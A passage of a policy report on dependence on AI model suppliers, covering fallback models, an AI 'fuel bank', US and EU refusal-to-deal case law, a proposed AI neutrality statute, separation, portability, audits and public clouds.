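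Leicht has only partly changed position. *The Moonshot* still calls access deals the best available option and ends by predicting that no government will really ask its cabinet for $500 billion. But Leicht now thinks those deals could fail, and that a cheaper national project would not help if they did.

### Are half measures worthless?

Leicht argues that a cheaper project solves neither problem. If the United States withholds its best models, a national model several months behind will not protect a country against those who have the better ones. If access stays open, the country could buy better models from abroad. Merchant uses the same reasoning to reject a proposal for Australia to spend about A$5 billion on domestic AI.

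The argument is convincing about independence but leaves out temporary cut-offs. Suppose an order took every American model offline for 19 days, the same length of time that Fable was unavailable. A government agency might lose $2 million a day with no model, but only $500,000 a day with an older one running in its own country. Over the 19 days, the older model would save the agency $28.5 million, which could pay for a large part of a small data centre. In June, the saving would have been much smaller because most customers could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's.

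A fallback also makes a country harder to threaten. Downloading an existing open model provides much of this protection without the cost of training a new one. Leicht accepts that weaker models are useful for tasks that do not need a frontier model, and supports encouraging companies to build them as long as this does not replace imports.

### A fuel bank for AI?

Nuclear power offers a cheaper model for sharing supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, opened a reserve in Kazakhstan in 2019 that holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large power reactor. Governments and an American nonprofit gave about $150 million to set up the reserve and run it for 20 years. A country can buy from the reserve if its own supply is interrupted, it cannot find fuel elsewhere and it complies with the agency's inspections.

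The reserve reassures countries because no single supplier controls it and its conditions are known in advance. An AI version could store models and set aside computing power in a neutral country, for members that lose access.

The comparison with nuclear fuel fits badly. Uranium keeps for decades, but a stored model starts to become outdated immediately. A reactor runs for a year or more on one delivery of fuel, whereas a model needs chips and electricity for every answer. Reactor fuel also requires much more enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it. By contrast, someone who obtains a model's weights can copy and misuse them right away, and inspectors cannot count the copies.

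The agency could also buy its uranium from commercial suppliers, but developers of closed frontier models do not sell their weights to international reserves. An AI fuel bank would therefore have to begin with open-weight models. Its members could share the cost of the chips, but they would need a new model every few months and would still depend on others to publish it.

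## Should the law oblige suppliers to serve?

Competition law gives customers little protection against a cut-off, because companies may usually choose whom they deal with. American law makes a narrow exception for monopolists, and European law makes a wider one. Several proposals would go further and require AI developers to treat their customers alike, as telephone companies have long had to.

### A ski ticket and a telephone network

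The Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, forbids gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals, but it does not forbid having a monopoly or charging monopoly prices. A refusal to deal rarely counts as exclusion. The leading case in which it did is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985).

Ski Co. owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket that let visitors ski all four. In 1978 Ski Co. offered Highlands an unusually small share of the revenue, and when Highlands declined, Ski Co. ended the ticket. It also refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price, explaining that "we will not support our competition". Highlands' share of the market fell from 20.5 percent to 12.5 percent within a few seasons. The Court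 upheld a verdict for Highlands because Ski Co. had turned down profitable sales and offered no efficiency reason for it.

The U.S. Supreme Court set the limits of that exception in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Congress had required local telephone companies to share their networks with competitors, but Verizon left many of their orders unfilled. Regulators made Verizon pay $13 million. A customer of one competitor then sued Verizon under the Sherman Act and lost.

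The Court placed Aspen Skiing "at or near the outer boundary" of what the Act prohibits. Ski Co. had cooperated voluntarily and then stopped, which suggested that it was giving up profit to hurt a rival. Verizon had never chosen to cooperate, and it sold the disputed parts of its network to nobody else. The Court also warned that forced sharing can discourage both companies from investing, and that judges are poorly placed to set prices and supervise service day to day.

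Creighton and Jacobson (2012) point out that even the three justices who did not join the majority's reasoning in Trinko wrote nothing to defend Aspen Skiing. The Aspen Skiing exception survives, but a customer would be unwise to rely on it.

### From newspapers to car dashboards

European law started from a similar position. In *Bronner* (1998), the European Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper group's refusal to carry a competitor's paper on its home-delivery rounds. It held that such a refusal is illegal only if it is likely to eliminate the competitor, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The competitor lost because it could sell its paper in shops or by post.

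The Court relaxed this test for digital platforms in February 2025. Enel, an Italian energy company, wanted its app for finding and reserving charging stations to work on Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million. To satisfy the Bronner test, the authority had argued that drivers had no other convenient and safe way to use the app (Copenhagen Business School, 2025). This argument was weak because Enel's app was doing well without Android Auto (Clifford Chance, *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice*, 2025).

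In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the Bronner test does not apply when a dominant company has built a platform for outsiders' use as well as its own. Refusing access can then be illegal even if access would only make the outsider's app more attractive.

The company may still refuse if access is technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security or integrity. Otherwise it has to build the connection within a reasonable time, and it can charge the cost plus a suitable profit.

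### What these tests mean for a model developer

Both laws apply only to companies with a great deal of market power. In Europe the usual standard is dominance, which the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025) describes as the ability to act largely independently of competitors, customers and suppliers. Menlo Ventures' spending estimates make dominance hard to prove for any single developer. OpenAI's share of spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27 percent in 2025, and a supplier that loses almost half its share in two years is not acting independently of its competitors.

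Ramzanali and Rajan, who wrote the Vanderbilt University proposal for AI neutrality, reply that such a market may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has real power for a few months after a major release. That can be long enough to ruin a start-up. A court case takes years, and the market leader may have changed twice before the court rules.

The table assumes that a developer has the necessary market power.

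| What the developer does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts off an existing API customer | Possibly illegal, if it gives up profit in order to weaken a rival | Possibly illegal, even if the customer can use another model |
| Gives a rival slower service | Very hard to challenge after Trinko | Possibly illegal, since judges have condemned Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results |
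| Never offers a model to outsiders | Almost certainly legal | Legal unless the model meets the strict Bronner test |

Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf resembles Aspen Skiing in several ways. Anthropic had been selling to Windsurf voluntarily, it still sold the same service to others, and Windsurf said it was willing to pay. Jared Kaplan's remark that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI is also similar to Ski Co.'s explanation for its own refusal.

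The important difference from Aspen Skiing is scarcity. Ski Co. gave up revenue when it refused to sell lift tickets. A developer that is short of chips can sell the same capacity to someone else, so refusing one customer may cost it nothing, and the best evidence of a wish to exclude is then missing. Anthropic said it was short of computing power, and a court would probably have to find that explanation false before it could apply Aspen Skiing.

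Under European law, an AI model's API looks much like the platform in the Android Auto ruling, because its developer builds it for outsiders to use. But Google can connect one more app to Android Auto with fairly few extra resources, while each additional customer of a model takes up chip capacity. A European court might therefore accept a chip shortage as a justification for refusing access, at least for a while.

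Both legal systems treat a developer more leniently if it never sells access to a model than if it starts selling access and then stops. A developer's lawyers could therefore reasonably advise it to keep its best model inside the company.

### The Vanderbilt neutrality rule

Ramzanali and Rajan want to replace these uncertain tests with a rule written for AI models. Their sample statute borrows its central wording from the Communications Act of 1934, which governs American telephone companies. It also resembles net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some websites' traffic over others'.

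The general duty prohibits "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers. It covers prices, speed, reliability, usage limits and access to new versions. It also applies when the customer is one of the developer's own investors, or a company that the developer owns, has invested in or partners with. A developer may still charge more for faster service, provided it offers the same choice to everyone in the same position.

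**The banned practices** are more specific. A developer may not:

- bundle a model with a product that the model does not need;
- favour its own affiliates when computing power is scarce;
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once;
- use confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with that app;
- make access conditional on any of these practices.

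Some of these would reach far into ordinary business. Read literally, the ban on bundling might stop a company from including a model in its office software. The scarcity clause would have mattered in April 2026, when Anthropic prioritized customers of its own products and API over subscribers who used independent programming tools.

**The transparency clause** requires a developer to publish, in an easily accessible place, its prices, its reasons for denying service and its policies on quality, including who gets priority. Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research in Fable 5 would probably have broken this clause, because Anthropic disclosed it deep in a 319-page document.

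**The exceptions** allow a developer to refuse companies controlled by a foreign adversary and customers on federal sanctions or security lists, and to do whatever other laws require. A further exception, for security, contains a drafting mistake. The exceptions are written as a list of things the law does not require a developer to do, and the last item is to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this frees developers from any duty to stop criminals, but the drafters evidently meant to let developers stop them.

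The rule has no minimum company size, so it would bind a start-up with ten customers as well as OpenAI. It does not require suppliers to give notice before cutting off access. Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the rule, but suggest the FTC, the communications regulator or a new agency, possibly alongside state prosecutors and private lawsuits. They prefer an act of Congress, because an FTC regulation would certainly be challenged in court and companies have little reason to restrain themselves. States could also act alone, as California did on net neutrality in 2018.

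### Who is "similarly situated"?

The statute does not define its most important phrase. The answer decides each of the following cases.

Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from restricting Windsurf's access. They are right if customers count as similarly situated when they buy the same service for the same kind of product, because Windsurf and Cursor both used Claude in programming tools. Anthropic could argue that Windsurf was in a different position because it was about to join Anthropic's main competitor. But the statute has no exception for rivals, and such an exception would defeat its purpose, so Windsurf has the better argument. The rule would still have let Anthropic ration computing power equally among all toolmakers, in which case Windsurf would have lost some access.

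OpenAI has a stronger case for cutting off Cursor after its sale to SpaceX, because OpenAI pointed to xAI's past breaches of its terms, and having an owner that has broken the rules distinguishes Cursor from other customers. However, the companies later agreed on safeguards that let Cursor keep its access, so a regulator could find a complete cut-off unreasonable because a milder measure was available.

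The sale also exposes a gap in the proposal. Ramzanali and Wheeler warned in May that Cursor and xAI would have an incentive to favour each other under one owner. The neutrality rule would stop SpaceX from giving Cursor better access to its Grok model than other toolmakers get, but it would not stop Cursor from steering its users towards Grok. The rule restrains developers, whereas Cursor chooses which models to list as an app.

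Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview for security reasons and let JPMorganChase use it before most other banks. This was discrimination if all banks are similarly situated, but a reasonable choice if a bank whose failure would harm more people is in a different position.

Once corrected, the security exception might make that question irrelevant. Nearly any limit on a model that can find software flaws helps "to prevent or respond to security incidents", so Anthropic could rely on the exception for all of Project Glasswing. Such a broad exception would also permit the favouritism that the rule is meant to prevent, because Anthropic could use it to defend giving its own Claude Security product a model that competing toolmakers need its approval to use.

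Removing the exception would be worse, since a developer might then have to sell a dangerous model to every paying customer or to none. A narrower exception could require the developer to publish its security criteria in advance and apply them to its own products. The Android Auto ruling offers another useful limit. It lets a company refuse access that would endanger the platform, but otherwise gives the company a reasonable time to find a safe way to provide access.

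Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer has good reason to refuse a customer that copies its model, but the statute does not mention copying, so the developer would have to show that the customer had acted deceptively or illegally. That might be difficult if it only suspected that a customer's new owner would start copying later.

### Why equal treatment may not be enough

A supplier can hurt a competitor even if it charges everyone the same price. Suppose a developer charges $25 a month per user for its model, including to its own programming tool, and sells that tool for $20 a month. The tool loses $5 per user on paper, but the $25 only moves from one part of the company to another. If running the model costs $10, the company makes $10 on each user. An independent toolmaker pays the full $25, so it cannot match the $20 price without losing money.

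*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) discusses stronger tools from the law of railways, telephones and other utilities. One is structural separation, which bars a company from competing with its customers. In 1906 Congress stopped railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they could not favour their own cargo. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider separating cloud computing from the businesses that depend on it, such as model development. Under such a rule, Google could not run both a cloud service and Gemini.

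Separation is easier to enforce than neutrality, because a regulator only has to check which businesses a company is in. But it has a bigger downside. A company that makes both a model and an app can sometimes serve users better than two separate companies could, and separation gives up that benefit even if no company has abused its position. Separation also doesn't guarantee access, since a separated cloud company could still refuse a customer or charge it more than others. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore see open-access rules as a complement to separation.

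Another tool is rate regulation, in which a regulator sets prices that cover costs and a reasonable return on investment. This could solve the $25 problem, but it suits products that change slowly. Anthropic's newest Mythos model costs about a third as much per token as the first one did in April, so a regulator that took a year to approve a price would have approved one that was already out of date.

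Narechania and Sitaraman would also extend open-access rules to chips. While chips are scarce, the law could require companies that design or manufacture them to serve customers equally. This would help start-ups that now wait behind the largest buyers, though someone would still have to decide what an equal share is when one customer wants a thousand chips and another wants a million.

### Making it easier to leave

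Rules that help customers switch suppliers avoid some of these difficulties, because nobody has to decide whether a refusal was reasonable. Telephone companies must let customers keep their numbers when moving to a competitor. The think tank CSET reports that AI developers can find it expensive to leave a cloud provider, partly because the clouds are technically incompatible. Some providers add to the cost with restrictive contracts or egress fees (charges for moving data out).

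CSET describes proposals to ban such fees and require clouds to work together. It considers this more practical than creating new cloud companies, since data centres may cost so much to build that only a few companies can survive. For models, Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common API that would let a developer send the same request to OpenAI or Google without rewriting its software.

Easier switching also reduces how badly a supplier can treat the customers who stay. In the earlier example, switching would cost the customer $30, and the supplier could worsen its terms by up to $40. If a common API cut the switching cost to $10, that limit would fall to $20.

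A common API would not transfer a company's past conversations or its connections to other software. Belo found that a second model did not restore these, so a portability rule would have to cover them too. Such a rule would be harder to write for an AI agent that has learned a company's habits, since some of what it has learned may be useless to a different model.

### How to catch a slowdown

Neutrality is hard to enforce because customers may not notice poor treatment, and those who do may be afraid to complain about a supplier they need. Besanson and Celani propose audits to address this. The duties they propose would apply only to a developer that many products depend on, that has kept a lead over its competitors, and whose major products compete with its customers'. This would exempt the small developers that the Vanderbilt rule covers.

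Such a developer would have three duties:

- Its own apps could not get materially better service than similar customers, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk.
- When its AI chooses an outside tool or service for a user, it would have to record the options, the choice and any business relationship that influenced it.
- It would have to offer similar customers the same terms and settle disputes quickly.

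An auditor would repeatedly measure how long the slowest requests take and how often the system turns requests away, comparing customers in the same region who pay for the same level of service. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating any gap above about 15 percent that persists over seven days without a documented reason. If the slowest 5 percent of requests take at least 4 seconds in the developer's own app and 4.8 seconds in a rival's, the gap is 20 percent and the auditor would ask why. If the rival's figure were 4.4 seconds, the gap would be 10 percent, too small to investigate.

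This method needs no access to the model's weights or to users' private data, but it would not catch everything. A developer could keep a rival 14 percent slower indefinitely. More seriously, tests of speed and errors would not reveal that a developer had substituted a weaker model for the one the customer paid for. Fable 5's hidden restriction made some answers worse without necessarily making them slower. An auditor would also have to test answer quality, which is harder because answers to the same question vary.

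A new law might also weaken older protections. In Trinko, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that competition law adds less where a regulator already has the power to order access. If Congress adopted a neutrality rule and the agency responsible did little to enforce it, a customer that sued under competition law might be less likely to win than before the rule.

### Would a duty to serve discourage investment?

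Companies spend billions of dollars on models partly because they hope to profit from an advantage, and they may spend less if the law makes them share it. The Supreme Court gave this risk to investment as a reason for protecting a company's right to refuse to supply others.

The objection is weaker against a neutrality rule than against forced sharing at a regulated price. A neutral developer can still charge a high price for a good model, as long as it charges similar customers the same. It loses only the extra profit from holding rivals back, which may be small. In the earlier break-even example, slowing a rival's service brought the developer $20 a month, while cutting the rival off cost it $250, so a ban on both would have cost the developer only the $20.

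The European judges took a similar view of Android Auto. They held that preserving incentives to invest did not justify applying the strict Bronner test to a platform its owner had built for outsiders. The owner can also charge for access.

The objection is stronger for a model that the developer has not yet offered to outsiders. The Vanderbilt proposal is meant for developers that offer an API to outsiders, so one that sold access to nobody could escape it. A developer that wants to favour its own products might therefore keep its next model to itself. Most developers could not now afford to lose the revenue, but a strict rule would make this option somewhat more tempting.

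### Supplying instead of regulating

A government could offer customers another supplier instead of telling existing ones whom to serve. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a public option, and CSET compares it to the US Postal Service, which competes with private carriers such as FedEx. A public cloud would let a start-up or a university turn down a private company's terms, and the competition might hold down prices for other customers.

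The American version has begun modestly with the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing power and data. CSET notes that private cloud companies administer it, so it does little to reduce dependence on them. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that such a programme could even strengthen the largest companies by giving them another big customer.

Some experts therefore want a cloud that the government owns and runs. They suggest creating it through Congress or the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon considered using against Anthropic. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government would own together.

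A public cloud would still have to buy chips from the same few companies. It could run open-weight models but would have no right to run Claude or GPT. Whoever ran it could also refuse customers. A federal judge found in August that the administration had punished Anthropic for public criticism, and such an administration might not treat a newspaper or an opposition party impartially as a customer. That risk would be lower under shared ownership than under government ownership.

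### Inputs beyond the law's reach

A neutrality rule for models would not cover the most concentrated inputs, such as gallium and lithography machines. The Vanderbilt statute would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing Fable in June 2026, because it allows developers to obey other laws and Anthropic was acting on government orders.

Governments also shape these markets through export controls and subsidies. The OECD observes that these measures can break up supply chains and entrench dominant companies, though a country cut off from imports may in time produce new competitors. Competition authorities can advise their governments on such measures but usually cannot block them.

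### Where the enforcers stand

In the United States, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson sees little need to intervene among model developers. *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Casper, 2026) reports that in August he called competition among developers "pretty ferocious", pointing to new models almost every week. Asked whether four or five large developers were enough, he gave no number but said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling.

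Ferguson worried more about chips, energy and construction. He feared that existing monopolies in those industries could squeeze AI developers, or that a company could buy control of a chokepoint.

This fits the concentration figures for the upstream inputs. But Windsurf lost its access in this kind of competitive market. Competition did limit the damage, because Windsurf had other models to offer.

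European enforcers have a stronger law, the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest online platforms from favouring their own products in certain ways. But Ramzanali and Wheeler reported in May that the European Commission had decided not to extend it to generative AI services. The Android Auto ruling still applies, though only to a company that an authority or court has found to be dominant.

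Britain's competition authority warned in 2024 that a few companies might come to control the market for models, but it has closed its inquiries into Anthropic's cloud partnerships.

Ferguson sees the greater danger upstream. The OECD found in December 2025 that several authorities were investigating AI chip designers, but none had completed a case about AI infrastructure. It urged authorities to watch for deals that escape merger review, such as hiring a start-up's key staff instead of buying the company. Google did this with Windsurf in 2025, paying $2.4 billion to hire some of its leaders and license its technology.

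Blocking a deal is easier than undoing a monopoly that a company built by itself. Under American law, Nvidia may keep its lead in AI chips and charge what customers will pay, so the FTC would have to prove that Nvidia had also excluded rivals illegally.
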